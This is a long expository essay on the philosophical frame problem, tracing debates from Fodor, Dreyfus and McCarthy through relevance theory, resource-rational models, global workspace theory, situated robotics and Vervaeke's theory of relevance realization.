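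That claim is also the weakest premise. Fodor supports it mainly by assuming that the higher cognitive processes are "notably similar" to scientific discovery, and scientists do judge a hypothesis partly by how it fits with everything else they accept. Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, objects that science is public, social and slow, whereas an individual thinks privately and fast. It took many people many years to find out what tree rings have to do with the sun, while R1 had a few minutes. Philosophers still disagree about the comparison between thought and science. Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels denied that it was useful, and *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* answered that everyday thinking is like scientific inference, though not exactly as Fodor claimed.

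Other critics think Fodor was describing an ideal reasoner. Dietrich and Fields (1995) connect his position with a commitment to ideal rationality in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*. Deise (2008) argues that Fodor's position depends on a norm of rationality that nothing could satisfy, and that Fodor infers a false description of how minds work from this norm. This criticism looks right. People hold inconsistent beliefs for years without noticing, so it seems unlikely that they weigh a new belief against all the others. If they only approximate Fodor's ideal, a computational theory needs to explain only the approximation.

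The claim about isotropy is harder to dismiss. People do sometimes connect things that nobody had connected before, especially when they reason by analogy, which Fodor called "isotropy in the purest form". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offered no obvious compromise that would deal with analogy, although it otherwise expressed little concern about the frame problem.

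### Hamlet's problem

In the 1987 essay, Fodor described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. If the robot stops thinking too early, it pulls out the bomb with the battery, and if it never stops, it is still outside when the bomb goes off.

The robot cannot stop once it has found everything important, because it would need to know that nothing important remained. In some simple logics, finding this out only takes enough computing time. Propositional logic, which deals with whole sentences joined by words such as "and" and "not", is decidable, so a program can always finish checking whether a given conclusion follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in such a system the computational and epistemological problems coincide. But a robot will probably need a richer logic that can also express statements about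 all or some objects. In that logic, no program is guaranteed to finish for every question, so a robot searching for a dangerous consequence may be unable to tell whether a little more searching would find one.

Sperber and Wilson report that Fodor also described the task as formalizing the difference between "kooky facts" and "computationally relevant ones". His example of a kooky fact is the fridgeon.

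### Fridgeons and grue

A particle is a fridgeon when, and only when, Fodor's refrigerator is on. Every particle in the universe therefore becomes a fridgeon when Fodor switches his fridge on and stops being one when he switches it off.

Fodor aimed the fridgeon example at the common sense law of inertia, which logicians justify by observing that most actions leave most things unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy first gives an easier objection, that some actions, such as setting off a bomb, change nearly everything in a room. Fridgeons raise a harder one. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, flicking one switch changes an astronomical number of facts, and the logicians' observation is no longer true. It holds only if we exclude such properties from the count.

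Anyone can write a short axiom stating that all particles are fridgeons while the fridge is on, so the difficulty is not one of notation. But if a program used the sleeping dog strategy and kept a separate entry for each particle, it would leave those entries unchanged when somebody switched off the fridge, and all of them would then be false. Nobody would build such a program, because everybody can see that fridgeons are silly, but Fodor asks what principle makes them silly.

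The encyclopedia compares this with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1954. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies only to green things before some future time t and only to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and also grue, since t has not arrived. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, yet the two predict different colours after t. Goodman concluded that generalizing from past cases works only with the right predicates, and Fodor concluded the same about assuming that things stay as they are.

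How much this matters depends on who chooses the predicates. An engineer who writes the list by hand will leave out fridgeons, just as people leave grue out of their conversations. The puzzle is more serious for a theory of how a mind acquires its own categories, because that theory cannot rely on an engineer's good sense. In either case, R1's puzzle is different, because R1 failed even with good categories like "bomb" and "wagon".

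### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking AI since well before this debate. Dennett remarks that Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) never mentions the frame problem, although many of its complaints about AI come close to it. In the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that an AI researcher who tries to specify what is relevant in each context is "faced with a regress of contexts".

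The kitchen robot with one list for making tea and another for cleaning has to work out which to do. A steaming kettle is a good sign of tea, but its owner might be using the steam to open an envelope, or boiling water to sterilise jam jars. To rule out jam-making, the robot should check for empty jars on the counter. But empty jars suggest jam-making only in some households, and in others they are waiting to be recycled. The robot has to recognise a context from certain features, but it can't pick out and interpret those features unless it already knows the wider context.

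The regress would stop if some features mattered in every context, because a program could always start from those. It does stop in chess, but Dreyfus thought ordinary life has no fixed set of contexts for rules to cover. In his view, a researcher in classical AI who expected enough rules to stop the regress in a kitchen too would be relying on successes in narrow domains.

It would also stop if, as Dreyfus thought, recognising a situation did not begin with selecting features from a neutral description. Wheeler explains that Dreyfus traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour and, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, proposed giving up that assumption.

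A rule-based robot could start with a guess, say that it is making tea, and change the guess when something does not fit, so the regress argument does not show that such a robot must fail. This is roughly how scripts were meant to work. The difficult part is then noticing that something does not fit. Dennett suggests that a good snack-making robot should be "surprised" to find that someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf, and that to be surprised it must have expected something else. If the robot had no expectations about whether glasses come off shelves, it would have nothing to revise when this one did not.

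### The AI researchers reply

In his 1987 reply, "We've Been Framed: Or Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem", Drew McDermott objected partly to how philosophers had used the name. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow question and finding a more descriptive name for the rest. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". Hayes replied to Fetzer's claim that the frame problem was a case of induction.

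They had a good case, because otherwise a logician who solved the problem as stated in 1969 would be told that the real problem was something else. But McCarthy was too confident about the narrow problem. In February 1985 he wrote that he agreed with McDermott that non-monotonic reasoning had "essentially solved" it. Within about a year, McDermott and Steve Hanks had shown that the leading non-monotonic logics could not establish that Fred, the man in their example, dies when somebody shoots him. Later methods did essentially solve the narrow problem.

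McDermott's more substantial argument was that people miss consequences too. A novice chess player can have all the information needed to see that a move loses the queen and still play it. If human intelligence is compatible with such mistakes, nobody can demand that a robot prove it has overlooked nothing. A robot that assumes facts stay the same unless it has reason to think otherwise, acts in time and occasionally misses a consequence may be doing about as well as a person.

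This reply draws on a good theory, bounded rationality. Herbert Simon and others had argued that we should judge a reasoner by how well it uses limited time and computing power. By that standard, the ordinary answer to Hamlet's problem is to stop thinking when more thought would probably not be worth the time and computing power. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concluded that bounded rationality could free the computational theory of mind from the frame problem, and that the problem remained only for idealised rationality. Dennett's essay supplies some of the evidence for this view. He describes people who carefully plan how to get a piano upstairs and then have to back out because of an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggests that people get by on sloppy plans, remembered stories about other people's blunders, and frequent checks as they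 go.

McCarthy also objected to Dennett's image of a walking encyclopedia that walks over a cliff. An encyclopedia with only knowledge in it would not walk anywhere, he wrote, because something has to use the knowledge. Since 1958 he had wanted a program that would reason from stored sentences to a conclusion about what to do and then do it, but he acknowledged that no such program existed. An easier goal was what he called a "Missouri program", apparently after the state's nickname, the "Show Me State". It would only check arguments for acting in a certain way. Given Dennett's plan for a midnight snack, it could confirm that the steps would produce one. (McCarthy's strongest criticism of the essay was that it put mayonnaise in a turkey sandwich.)

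Even at its strongest, this reply does not explain how people get things right as often as they do. People are more likely to make some mistakes than others. Someone pulling a wagon out of a room might forget to close the door but would be unlikely to overlook a bomb on the wagon, and nobody stops to prove that moving it won't change the colour of the walls. Dennett adds that even people who rely on remembering past mistakes have to recall the right one at the right moment.

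Fodor raised a similar objection to rules of thumb. A designer can limit what a robot considers, for example to objects that touch the thing it is about to move. The robot would then notice the bomb but not the child standing in the doorway. Any such limit reflects a judgment about what is relevant, and pointing out that people also use limits doesn't explain how they choose sensible ones.

The reply in the earlier encyclopedia entry is that a limit on computation need not be a limit on information, so a robot with thirty seconds to think may still use any fact it has. This is true, and the time limit does prevent endless deliberation, but R2D1's survival would then depend on which implications it had considered before it stopped. A Missouri program has the same problem, since it can check the argument about the bomb only after another part of the robot has produced it.

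Sperber and Wilson later judged that Fodor's concerns were "wrongly framed" but worth addressing. McCarthy himself wrote that most AI programs of the time worked only because somebody had debugged the particular collection of facts they were given. He added that a program that had drawn only true conclusions could start drawing false ones when its users added more truths. People make plenty of mistakes in kitchens, but learning another fact about the kitchen doesn't usually stop them from making tea.

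## 1986 to 2015: explanations of how people manage

Most people can make tea without reviewing everything they know about physics or their neighbours, and they seldom miss anything serious. A theory of how they do this must explain both why they consider so little and why what they consider is usually useful. *What’s the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow 2013) describes a method that accounts only for speed, which is to consult just the top three items on one's grocery list. This would make any decision faster, but the items would almost never be useful in making it.

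### Effect and effort

Sperber and Wilson, an anthropologist and a linguist, set out relevance theory in a 1986 book on communication. Ten years later, they discussed Fodor's frame problem. Fodor found it mysterious that people could take all their relevant evidence into account, and Sperber and Wilson argued that people always use some of it and never all of it. In their example, someone planning dinner for Granny chooses osso bucco, an Italian veal dish, because she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for the dish. Granny once complained that good veal had become impossible to find, but the cook doesn't think of that. Sperber and Wilson add that if rationality required all the available evidence, there would be no reason to stop at one's own memory, because the cook could also consult libraries and ask Grandpa.

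They define how relevant a piece of information is to a particular person at a particular time by two quantities. Its cognitive effect is the difference it makes to what the person believes, and its processing effort is how hard the brain must work to achieve that effect. Other things being equal, relevance rises with effect and falls with effort.

Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. The news that you have won $500 is more relevant than the news that you have won one of the three prizes, because it has all the same effects and others, for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a sentence from which you could deduce that you have won $500 only after working out that 49 is not the square root of 2,207, because that sentence has the same effects but takes more effort.

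Nobody could calculate these quantities for every combination of a new fact and an old belief. Sperber and Wilson propose that people instead consider whatever is easiest to notice together with whatever comes most easily to mind. This works only if what is easy to notice and recall tends to be relevant, and they think evolution and learning have made that roughly true. People pay more attention to moving objects than to still ones, and more to their own children than to other people's. Seeing a snake makes beliefs about snakes easier to recall than unrelated beliefs.

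The theory also answers Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. A person always has several trains of thought competing for the brain's resources. A train of thought gets more resources while its effects are growing and loses them if its effects dwindle for longer than a grace period. To manage this, the brain only has to detect changes in the effects, not compute their totals, just as a blindfolded walker can climb a hill by feeling for the upward slope. Sperber and Wilson accept that people will drop some promising thoughts too early, and remark that any one person's chances of making a scientific discovery are in fact slim.

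Sperber and Wilson also reply to Fodor's example of fridgeons. Anyone who learns that Fodor's fridge is on can infer that every particle in the universe is now a fridgeon, but nothing further follows from this. Someone who learns that food is in the fridge can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and can draw further conclusions from those facts. Concepts that yield no further inferences are not worth the effort. This seems a better answer than calling fridgeons silly, though it doesn't exclude every odd concept. Sperber and Wilson concede that astrology is rich in inferences, and fall back on the point that minds mostly serve their biological function through theories that are roughly true.

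Relevance theory is strongest on conversation, because speaking to someone raises a definite expectation of relevance, which gives the listener a particular level of relevance to look for. A stray thought comes with no indication of how useful it would be to think about it further.

Outside conversation, Sperber and Wilson's explanation depends almost entirely on the assumption that what comes easily to mind is usually relevant. Chiappe and Kukla objected that a theorist could explain any result afterwards by choosing groupings of memories to fit it. Sperber and Wilson replied that psychologists can test such groupings, for example by measuring whether one idea makes another easier to recall. They also admitted that they had no theory of memory.

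### Choosing a rule of thumb

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that limits a search, such as accepting the first option that is good enough. Fodor objected in 2000 that anything a person knows might be relevant to which heuristic to use, so choosing one would require another heuristic, and so on without end.

Chow thinks this regress is avoidable. A few features of a problem could trigger a heuristic directly, without a decision. Or the heuristic could be part of how the mind works, so that a person follows it without selecting it. Such a system would sometimes make mistakes, as people do.

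Wheeler's dilemma is harder to escape. If people apply a mental shortcut only in suitable contexts, they still need a way to recognise those contexts. If they apply it everywhere, it will shorten the search, but there is no reason to expect that what it leaves out will be irrelevant. Chow's triggers avoid the endless regress, but a theory that relies on them still has to explain why people have good triggers.

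The philosopher Richard Samuels is the main defender of the heuristic reply. In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, Samuels (2010) argues that no version of the relevance problem gives grounds for rejecting the classical view of thought as computation over representations. Some versions assume that people are much better at finding what is relevant than they are. Others wrongly attribute commitments to the classical view. The rest are hard research questions that any theory of the mind has to answer, so they don't count against the classical view in particular.

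Samuels also replied to Fodor's argument about simplicity, in a passage Chow quotes, that people may well fail at exactly those judgments that would require consulting too many of their beliefs. Researchers could in principle test this, and such failures would be evidence for the classical view.

Chow agrees that nobody should ask for guarantees, but thinks Samuels leaves people's successes unexplained. Samuels compares the mind's heuristics to web search, which is fast but doesn't determine relevance. When heuristics work well in software, a programmer has usually decided beforehand which information matters for which task. The rule "stop when the answer is good enough" similarly leaves out what sets the standard and how anyone can tell that an answer has met it. Chow also doubts that the best-studied heuristics, those of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, are general enough.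 They work best for choices between two options that the person knows little about, but most everyday choices involve several familiar options.

Chow's own explanation is that people keep their knowledge well organised. Someone looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a bookcase with hundreds of books can go straight to Conan Doyle if the owner shelves them by author. If the owner shelves them by genre, the searcher can move on after seeing *Pride and Prejudice* and look nearby after seeing *Murder on the Orient Express*. If the books are in random order, no search method will work well except by luck. Similarly, simple heuristics can find useful knowledge in a well-organised memory.

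Chow therefore thinks people don't solve the frame problem, if solving it means making sure that they have missed nothing relevant. Outside science, philosophy and other high-stakes reasoning, they hardly try. But their memory is organised so that the right knowledge is usually easy to retrieve, and Chow admits that cognitive scientists struggle to explain how. The main open question then becomes how memory is organised, rather than how people search for what is relevant. This is some progress, because psychologists can study memory without first settling what rationality requires.

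### A price for every cause

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, gave the trade-off between accuracy and effort a mathematical form. They assume that a person's causal knowledge is equivalent to a large network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability attached to each influence. The whole network is too big to use, so the person reasons with a smaller one that leaves some variables out. The best smaller network is the one that minimises this sum:

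KL(P ‖ P\*) + c(P\*)

P stands for the full network's probabilities for the possible answers to a question, given the evidence, and P\* for the smaller network's probabilities. The second term, c(P\*), is the cost of using the smaller network, for example a fixed charge for each variable in it. The first term, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much information the person loses by using P\* instead of P:

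KL(P ‖ P\*) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / P\*(x)]

The sum runs over every possible answer x and is in bits. It is zero when the two networks agree. A variable is therefore worth including only if the information lost by leaving it out outweighs the effort of thinking about it.

In their example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and the question is whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be going cycling, or she may have lost her usual gloves. Suppose each of these is true half the time, and either is enough to make her wear the cycling gloves. Suppose also that she always has her bicycle when she goes cycling, and that without any of these causes there is still a 5% chance that she wears the gloves and a 5% chance that she has her bicycle.

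On the full network, the probability that Mary has her bicycle is about 67%. Someone who never thinks of the lost gloves would put it at about 95%. The divergence between the two estimates is about 0.59 bits (−0.34 for "yes" plus 0.93 for "no"). Considering the lost gloves is therefore worthwhile if the effort counts for less than 0.59, on a scale where losing one bit counts for 1. The loss in this example is unusually large. Icard and Goodman averaged the loss over more than seven million settings of the probabilities and got only 0.06 bits.

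The formula gives a clear meaning to "irrelevant". If you already know that Mary is going cycling, you learn nothing more about the bicycle from her gloves, so ignoring them saves effort and loses no information. The formula also explains why people can ignore facts that are slightly relevant. Today's weather might depend on an endless series of earlier days. In a simple weather model with a penalty of 0.02 for each day considered, it was best to consider between one and three days, depending on how long each type of weather tended to last.

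Ignoring a cause can even lead to better decisions. Suppose somebody guesses about Mary's bicycle by imagining one case drawn at random from the network's probabilities. The guess is right about 56% of the time with the full network and about 66% of the time with the smaller one, because the smaller network's exaggerated probability makes the person choose the likelier answer more often.

The formula only partly matches how people reason. Experiments have found that people overlook alternative causes more often when they predict an effect from a cause than when they work back from an effect to its cause. This fits the formula, which gives an average loss of 0.36 bits for prediction and roughly 0.9 to 1.7 bits for diagnosis, depending on how often the effect happens by itself. But someone who guesses from a single imagined case would lose more by overlooking a cause in prediction, so the explanation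 works only if people estimate probabilities more carefully than that. People also ignore alternative causes even when doing so makes their predictions badly wrong. Icard and Goodman suggest that the mind may adjust its habits to broad types of question rather than to each case.

A person can't use the formula to decide what to think about, because calculating the loss requires the full network's answer, and anyone who had that answer would not need the smaller network. Dennett's robot R2D1 had much the same problem, since it derived every implication in order to ignore the irrelevant ones. Icard and Goodman acknowledge that their analysis takes a "god's eye" view and leaves open how the mind picks the right network in time. Their analysis does provide a standard for judging whether someone ignored the right things.

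### Many specialists and one broadcast

In *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, Shanahan and Baars (2005) argue that R2D1 misled philosophers. The robot works through a long list one item at a time, a design they call absurd. Baars had proposed in 1988 that the brain works quite differently, in what became known as global workspace theory.

Many specialist processes run at once in the brain, each handling, for example, an aspect of vision, planning or language. They work unconsciously, and they compete and cooperate for access to a workspace with limited capacity. When one process gets access, the workspace broadcasts that process's information to all the others, which can then respond. According to the theory, this broadcast information is what a person is conscious of. Thoughts therefore come one at a time, although each results from many parallel computations.

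Shanahan and Baars illustrate this with an inkblot that looks like an elephant. A central process would have to check the blot for a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. With a global workspace, a process that responds only to elephant shapes is always running. It responds strongly to this blot, gets access to the workspace and makes "elephant" available to every other process.

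The same mechanism could explain how someone making tea responds to finding a neighbour's heart tablets in the cup. A process that recognises medicines would respond even though the task is to make tea. Once the tablets were in the workspace, another process might supply the memory that the neighbour had visited that morning, so the person would not have to search for either fact.

Analogy is the hardest case for theories of this kind, since it can link any two areas of knowledge. Shanahan and Baars examine several computer models of it. One, MAC/FAC ("many are called", "few are chosen"), makes a quick, rough comparison between the current problem and every case in its memory, then compares the most promising ones in detail. If each stored case has its own processor, searching a million cases takes no longer than searching a hundred. Shanahan and Baars prefer a model called LISA, which considers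 one proposition at a time while all of its long-term memory responds in parallel. It fits the workspace more closely and reproduces more of the difficulties people have with analogies.

There is also evidence that the brain broadcasts conscious information widely. In a 2001 brain-imaging experiment, words that people consciously saw produced activity across wide areas of the brain. When another image masked the same words from awareness, they activated only the areas that process written words. Such results don't show that the information the brain broadcasts is usually the relevant information.

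That depends on what settles the competition. Shanahan and Baars suggest in a footnote that each process could assign a value to its own relevance, and a central mechanism could then select the highest. For an inkblot, the value might simply measure how much the blot resembles an elephant. But a close resemblance can be irrelevant. A stain on the wall that looks exactly like an elephant should not occupy the mind of someone carrying a bomb out of the room. To rate the stain low, the elephant process would have to take account of the bomb, which has nothing to do with elephants. The broadcast could give the process information about the bomb, but Shanahan and Baars don't explain how the process should then adjust its rating.

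They show that a mind can draw on knowledge from anywhere without one central process having to examine it all, which is a good answer to the computational frame problem. But their conclusion that the proposal dissolves "the spectre of the frame problem" is too strong, because they distribute the judgment of relevance among many processes without explaining what makes those judgments good.

### Skilled coping without a search

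Dreyfus thought these puzzles came from picturing the mind as receiving meaningless data and then having to work out what matters. Wheeler explains that Dreyfus's remedy, which he took from Heidegger, was to give up internal representations and recognise that people are always in some meaningful situation already. Heidegger called this condition thrownness.

Heidegger observed that we hear a motorcycle or a woodpecker, and that hearing a pure noise takes an artificial frame of mind. Someone making tea likewise sees a cup to drink from, not a white cylinder that needs interpreting. In Dreyfus's account, a skilled person enters a situation ready for what normally turns up in it. If he is right, the regress of contexts never starts, because people don't have to add relevance to neutral facts.

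This is a convincing description of how making tea feels, but Wheeler points out that it doesn't specify a mechanism, and that cognitive scientists have no good reason to give up their existing approach until somebody offers one. He found part of a mechanism in situated robotics, which began with Rodney Brooks's work around 1990. Engineers in this field avoid detailed internal models of the world, which take a lot of work to build and keep up to date. Instead, their robots sense their surroundings repeatedly as they act. A kitchen robot of this type might store nothing about the spoon that could become false.

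Wheeler's favourite example is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which has to find a male by his song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves towards that side. Two nerve cells connect the ears to the movement, and their timing matches the rhythm of her own species' song. Other sounds don't steer her, so she doesn't have to sort through them to find the relevant one. Wheeler argues that such a mechanism has its context built in, because it works only in the situation it suits.

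Wheeler thinks collections of such mechanisms could deal with relevance within a context. They can include some representations, though Dreyfus wanted to exclude these altogether. For example, another robot Wheeler describes finds its way to a light by making a temporary map of nearby obstacles before each movement.

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) argued that AI of this kind needed to be more Heideggerian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his charge that Brooks's robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to "context or changing significance". Webb's account of the cricket supports his point. If that account is right, a loudspeaker playing the right rhythm should attract the cricket as well as a male would. Evolution solved one problem of relevance for the cricket in advance,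 much as a script's writer does for a program.

People also cope when the context changes, and neither philosopher explains much about the mechanism. Dreyfus preferred the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. In Freeman's account, past experience leaves the brain with a repertoire of attractors, which are patterns that its activity tends to settle into. These patterns classify the possible responses to a situation. For harder cases, such as analogies, Dreyfus held that our general familiarity with the world lets us step back and figure out what is relevant. According to the encyclopedia, he doesn't explain how we do that.

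To explain how people handle changes of context, Wheeler proposes a system in which each part affects, and is affected by, many others at the same time. Such a system could reorganise itself in ways that a set of fixed mechanisms could not. But the weather can do this too, and it has no sense of relevance, so Wheeler would still need to explain why a brain of this type tends to reorganise itself in useful ways.

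### What each explanation takes for granted

| Explanation | What it explains best | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance theory and heuristics | Why people stop thinking before they have considered everything | What comes easily to mind is usually relevant |
| Resource-rational models | When it is reasonable to ignore a cause one knows about | A full causal network, and a known cost for each part of it |
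| Global workspace theory | How knowledge from any area can contribute without a central search | Each specialist process rates its own relevance well |
| Embodied coping | How skilled action can begin without sorting through facts | The person or animal already has habits that fit the situation |

Most of these explanations are compatible, and some could fill gaps in others. The workspace needs a way to rate each process's output, and Sperber and Wilson's idea of favouring thoughts whose effects are growing might provide one. Researchers could then use Icard and Goodman's formula to check whether the selected thoughts were worth the processing they required. Only Dreyfus's rejection of all representations is hard to combine with the rest, and Wheeler's robot examples suggest that an account of coping need not reject them all.

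The example of the heart tablets shows where these theories depend on their assumptions. Suppose the person making tea has never found medicine in a cup before. Relevance theory can explain why they stop, provided that odd objects catch their attention and they quickly think of illness. Global workspace theory can explain it if the process that recognises medicines gives itself a high enough rating. Icard and Goodman's formula applies only if the person's causal network already connects stray tablets with a neighbour's health, and a mechanism like the cricket's would need some earlier tuning to tablets. In each case, much of the explanation depends on what evolution or past learning has already provided, and none of these theories explains in any detail how learning provides it.

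## 2012 to 2026: the theory of relevance realization

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, has tried to explain the sense of relevance that those theories take for granted. He calls it relevance realization, the continuing, self-adjusting process by which a cognitive agent comes to treat some things as important and ignore the rest. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (2012), Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards argue that the need to explain this process arises throughout cognitive science, and that the process is becoming the criterion for what counts as cognitive. They say they offer only "the beginnings of a theory". In *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, Vervaeke and Ferraro applied the idea to the study of wisdom.

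### Abilities that presuppose relevance

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a problem as a starting state, a goal, a set of possible actions and constraints on using them. A solver looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. If twenty actions are possible at each step and the solution takes ten steps, there are about ten trillion sequences, so the solver needs rules of thumb. But the search can't begin until somebody has specified the goal and the actions. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Vervaeke co-wrote, points out that rules of thumb don't help with this, since they too presuppose that the solver has picked out the relevant features.

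Categorization has the same difficulty. People put things in one category because they are similar, but any two objects are similar in endless ways. A teacup and a heart tablet, for example, both weigh less than a piano. Vervaeke argues in *Ep. 29* of his lecture series *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* that only similarity in relevant respects counts. He also argues that speakers have to convey more than they can say. Someone who says "the kettle's on" may be inviting a visitor to stay, and the visitor has to work out which of the remark's possible implications matters. A rational person likewise has to leave most of the evidence unexamined, or they will still be thinking when they need to act, as Dennett's robot R2D1 was.

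Vervaeke and his co-authors conclude that these abilities cannot explain relevance, since each already depends on it. A theorist who says that people find the relevant facts by categorising their situation still has to explain how they categorise it. An explanation has to start from processes that do not judge relevance.

That seems correct and is a useful condition to put on any theory in this area. It is less clear that the abilities all depend on the same process. Walking, swimming and flying all require propulsion, but no single organ provides it. A visual system that filters out wallpaper and a listener who catches a hint may be using quite different processes, even though both can be described as picking out what is relevant.

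### Why there might be no science of relevance

Scientists study categories whose members have a lot in common. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of pure gold has learned something about all gold. In a lecture passage that Lesser reproduces in *15 • The Relevance Problem*, Vervaeke says such categories have "systematic import", a term he takes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill.

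The things relevant to somebody on a given morning don't form a category of this kind. They might include a spoon, a smell of gas and the date of a neighbour's holiday. Studying the spoon would reveal nothing about the smell, and by the afternoon the spoon may no longer matter. Relevance also depends on the organism. Jaeger and colleagues compare a paramecium and a porpoise, which both live in water. For the tiny paramecium, water is like syrup, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices the thickness and needs a streamlined body instead.

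Vervaeke therefore holds that there can be a scientific theory of how relevance is realized, but not of relevance itself. The second claim is too strong, because relevant things may share a relation to the person even though they share no intrinsic property. Arsenic and snake venom have little chemistry in common, yet toxicologists have a general account of how dose relates to harm. Sperber and Wilson's definition of relevance by effect and effort is the same sort of general account, as is Icard and Goodman's formula.

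Vervaeke and colleagues say that their framework clears up gaps and confusions in Sperber and Wilson's theory. Jaeger and colleagues dismiss that theory more quickly, saying that it concerns the interpretation of utterances and applies only to language. This is unfair, because Sperber and Wilson also applied it to someone silently planning dinner for their grandmother.

### The comparison with Darwin

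Biologists cannot list the traits that make an organism fit, because thick fur that saves an animal in the Arctic would kill it in a desert. Darwin instead described a process in which organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variations, and some organisms leave more offspring than others. This process keeps producing organisms that suit their surroundings, whatever those are.

Vervaeke wants a theory of relevance with the same form as the theory of natural selection. In *Episode 30* of the lectures, he describes natural selection as a "virtual engine" that regulates the cycle of reproduction. He proposes that the brain also has a virtual engine, which keeps adjusting what a person finds relevant as the world changes. He says he is building towards something stronger than an analogy.

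The comparison works well in that fitness and relevance both depend on context and both come in degrees. It also supports a weaker version of the claim about science, because biologists have general definitions of fitness, such as the expected number of surviving offspring, even though they have no list of fit traits. Jaeger and colleagues themselves note that the comparison is limited, because they regard relevance as a real property of an organism in its environment and fitness as an abstraction from all the things the organism can do to get by.

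A more serious limit is that theorists of relevance have no measure as simple as counting offspring, which lets biologists measure fitness without knowing what caused it. Theorists could instead use the quality of the resulting decision or the information lost by ignoring a fact. Without some independent measure, the claim that a mind has adapted to what is relevant may mean only that it attended to something.

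Natural selection also works after the event. Many pale moths can die on sooty trees before dark moths become common, but Dennett's first robot, R1, had only one chance to deal with its bomb. A mind has to reject most bad plans before acting on them, so it needs some way to estimate their results, and the estimate has to take the bomb into account. Darwin's theory doesn't have to explain how unfit organisms are identified, because death does the selecting. A theory of thought has to explain what selects plans instead.

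### Opposing processes

Vervaeke's candidate is a set of opposing processes. In *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he argues that they follow "logistical" norms, which concern the good use of limited resources, rather than logical norms, which concern truth. The main logistical norms are efficiency and resiliency. A kitchen drawer with only one good knife in it is efficient, because the knife does most jobs and nothing sits unused. Adding a tin opener, a corkscrew and a fish scaler makes the drawer less efficient but more resilient, because its owner can then do jobs the knife can't.

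Vervaeke takes the body's control of arousal as a model. One branch of the autonomic nervous system speeds up the heart and prepares the body for action, and another slows the heart and favours rest and digestion. Each branch is biased towards its own effect, but their balance shifts with the situation. A sudden noise strengthens the first, and a quiet room lets the second prevail. The level of arousal therefore roughly suits the situation, although neither branch calculates the right level. He calls this opponent processing.

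Vervaeke and colleagues propose three pairs of opposing processes for thought:

- Cognitive scope concerns how general the mind's processing is. Compression looks for a pattern that covers many cases, as a scientist does by drawing one line through scattered measurements. Particularization keeps what is peculiar to the case at hand.
- Cognitive tempering concerns timing. Exploitation means staying with what has paid off, and exploration means looking elsewhere. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, favours staying. Inhibition of return, a reluctance to look again at a place one has just inspected, favours moving on.
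- Cognitive prioritization concerns how the mind distributes effort among its goals. It can focus on one goal or diversify across several, and internal states such as hunger shift the weights.

The example of the person who finds a neighbour's heart tablets in a teacup shows how the pairs might work together. Compression groups the tablets with spoons and other things to tip out, which lets the person empty the cup quickly on other mornings. Particularization registers the foil strip and the printed name. Exploitation favours continuing to make tea, while inhibition of return draws the eyes away from the kettle and back to the cup. Thirst competes with concern for the neighbour, but less strongly if the person has just had a drink. If the balance shifts far enough towards the tablets, the person stops and asks whose they are, without having ranked every fact about the kitchen.

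But they have to tip the right way, and the theory needs to explain why they would. Suppose a toy program gives the kettle a value of 0.6, because watching it has been useful in the past, and gives the cup a value of 0.5. Each turn, the program looks at the object with the higher value, then subtracts 0.2 from that object's value for the next turn only. It looks at the kettle, then at the cup (0.5 against 0.4), then at the kettle again. If it subtracts only 0.05, the kettle's value is still higher, at 0.55, and the program never looks at the cup.

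So opposing processes can produce a sensible compromise that neither process represents, but whether they do depends on a number that somebody has to choose. In the toy example, the programmer also chose the kettle and the cup as the places to look. A critic could fairly say that the theory has replaced the question "how does the mind find what is relevant?" with "how does the mind set the weights?", and that the second question has received less attention than it deserves.

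Vervaeke's side replies that no correct setting exists in advance. *Rationality and relevance realization* connects the conflict between efficiency and robustness with the bias-variance dilemma in statistics. A simple rule makes mistakes because it ignores detail, but a more detailed one can mistake accidents for patterns. Which mistakes are worse depends on the surroundings, so an organism in unknown territory cannot choose the right balance beforehand and has to keep adjusting it. Jaeger and colleagues describe this as a loop in which the agent tries a strategy, assesses its progress and changes its priorities, which then affect how it assesses progress.

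This is more than a new label, because a brain might or might not contain such a loop. The loop explains how someone gets better at making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen. It explains much less about the tablets, because the person has never met the situation before and gets no feedback until after deciding. The weights have to be roughly right the first time, and for that the theory, like its rivals, depends on past learning about medicines and neighbours.

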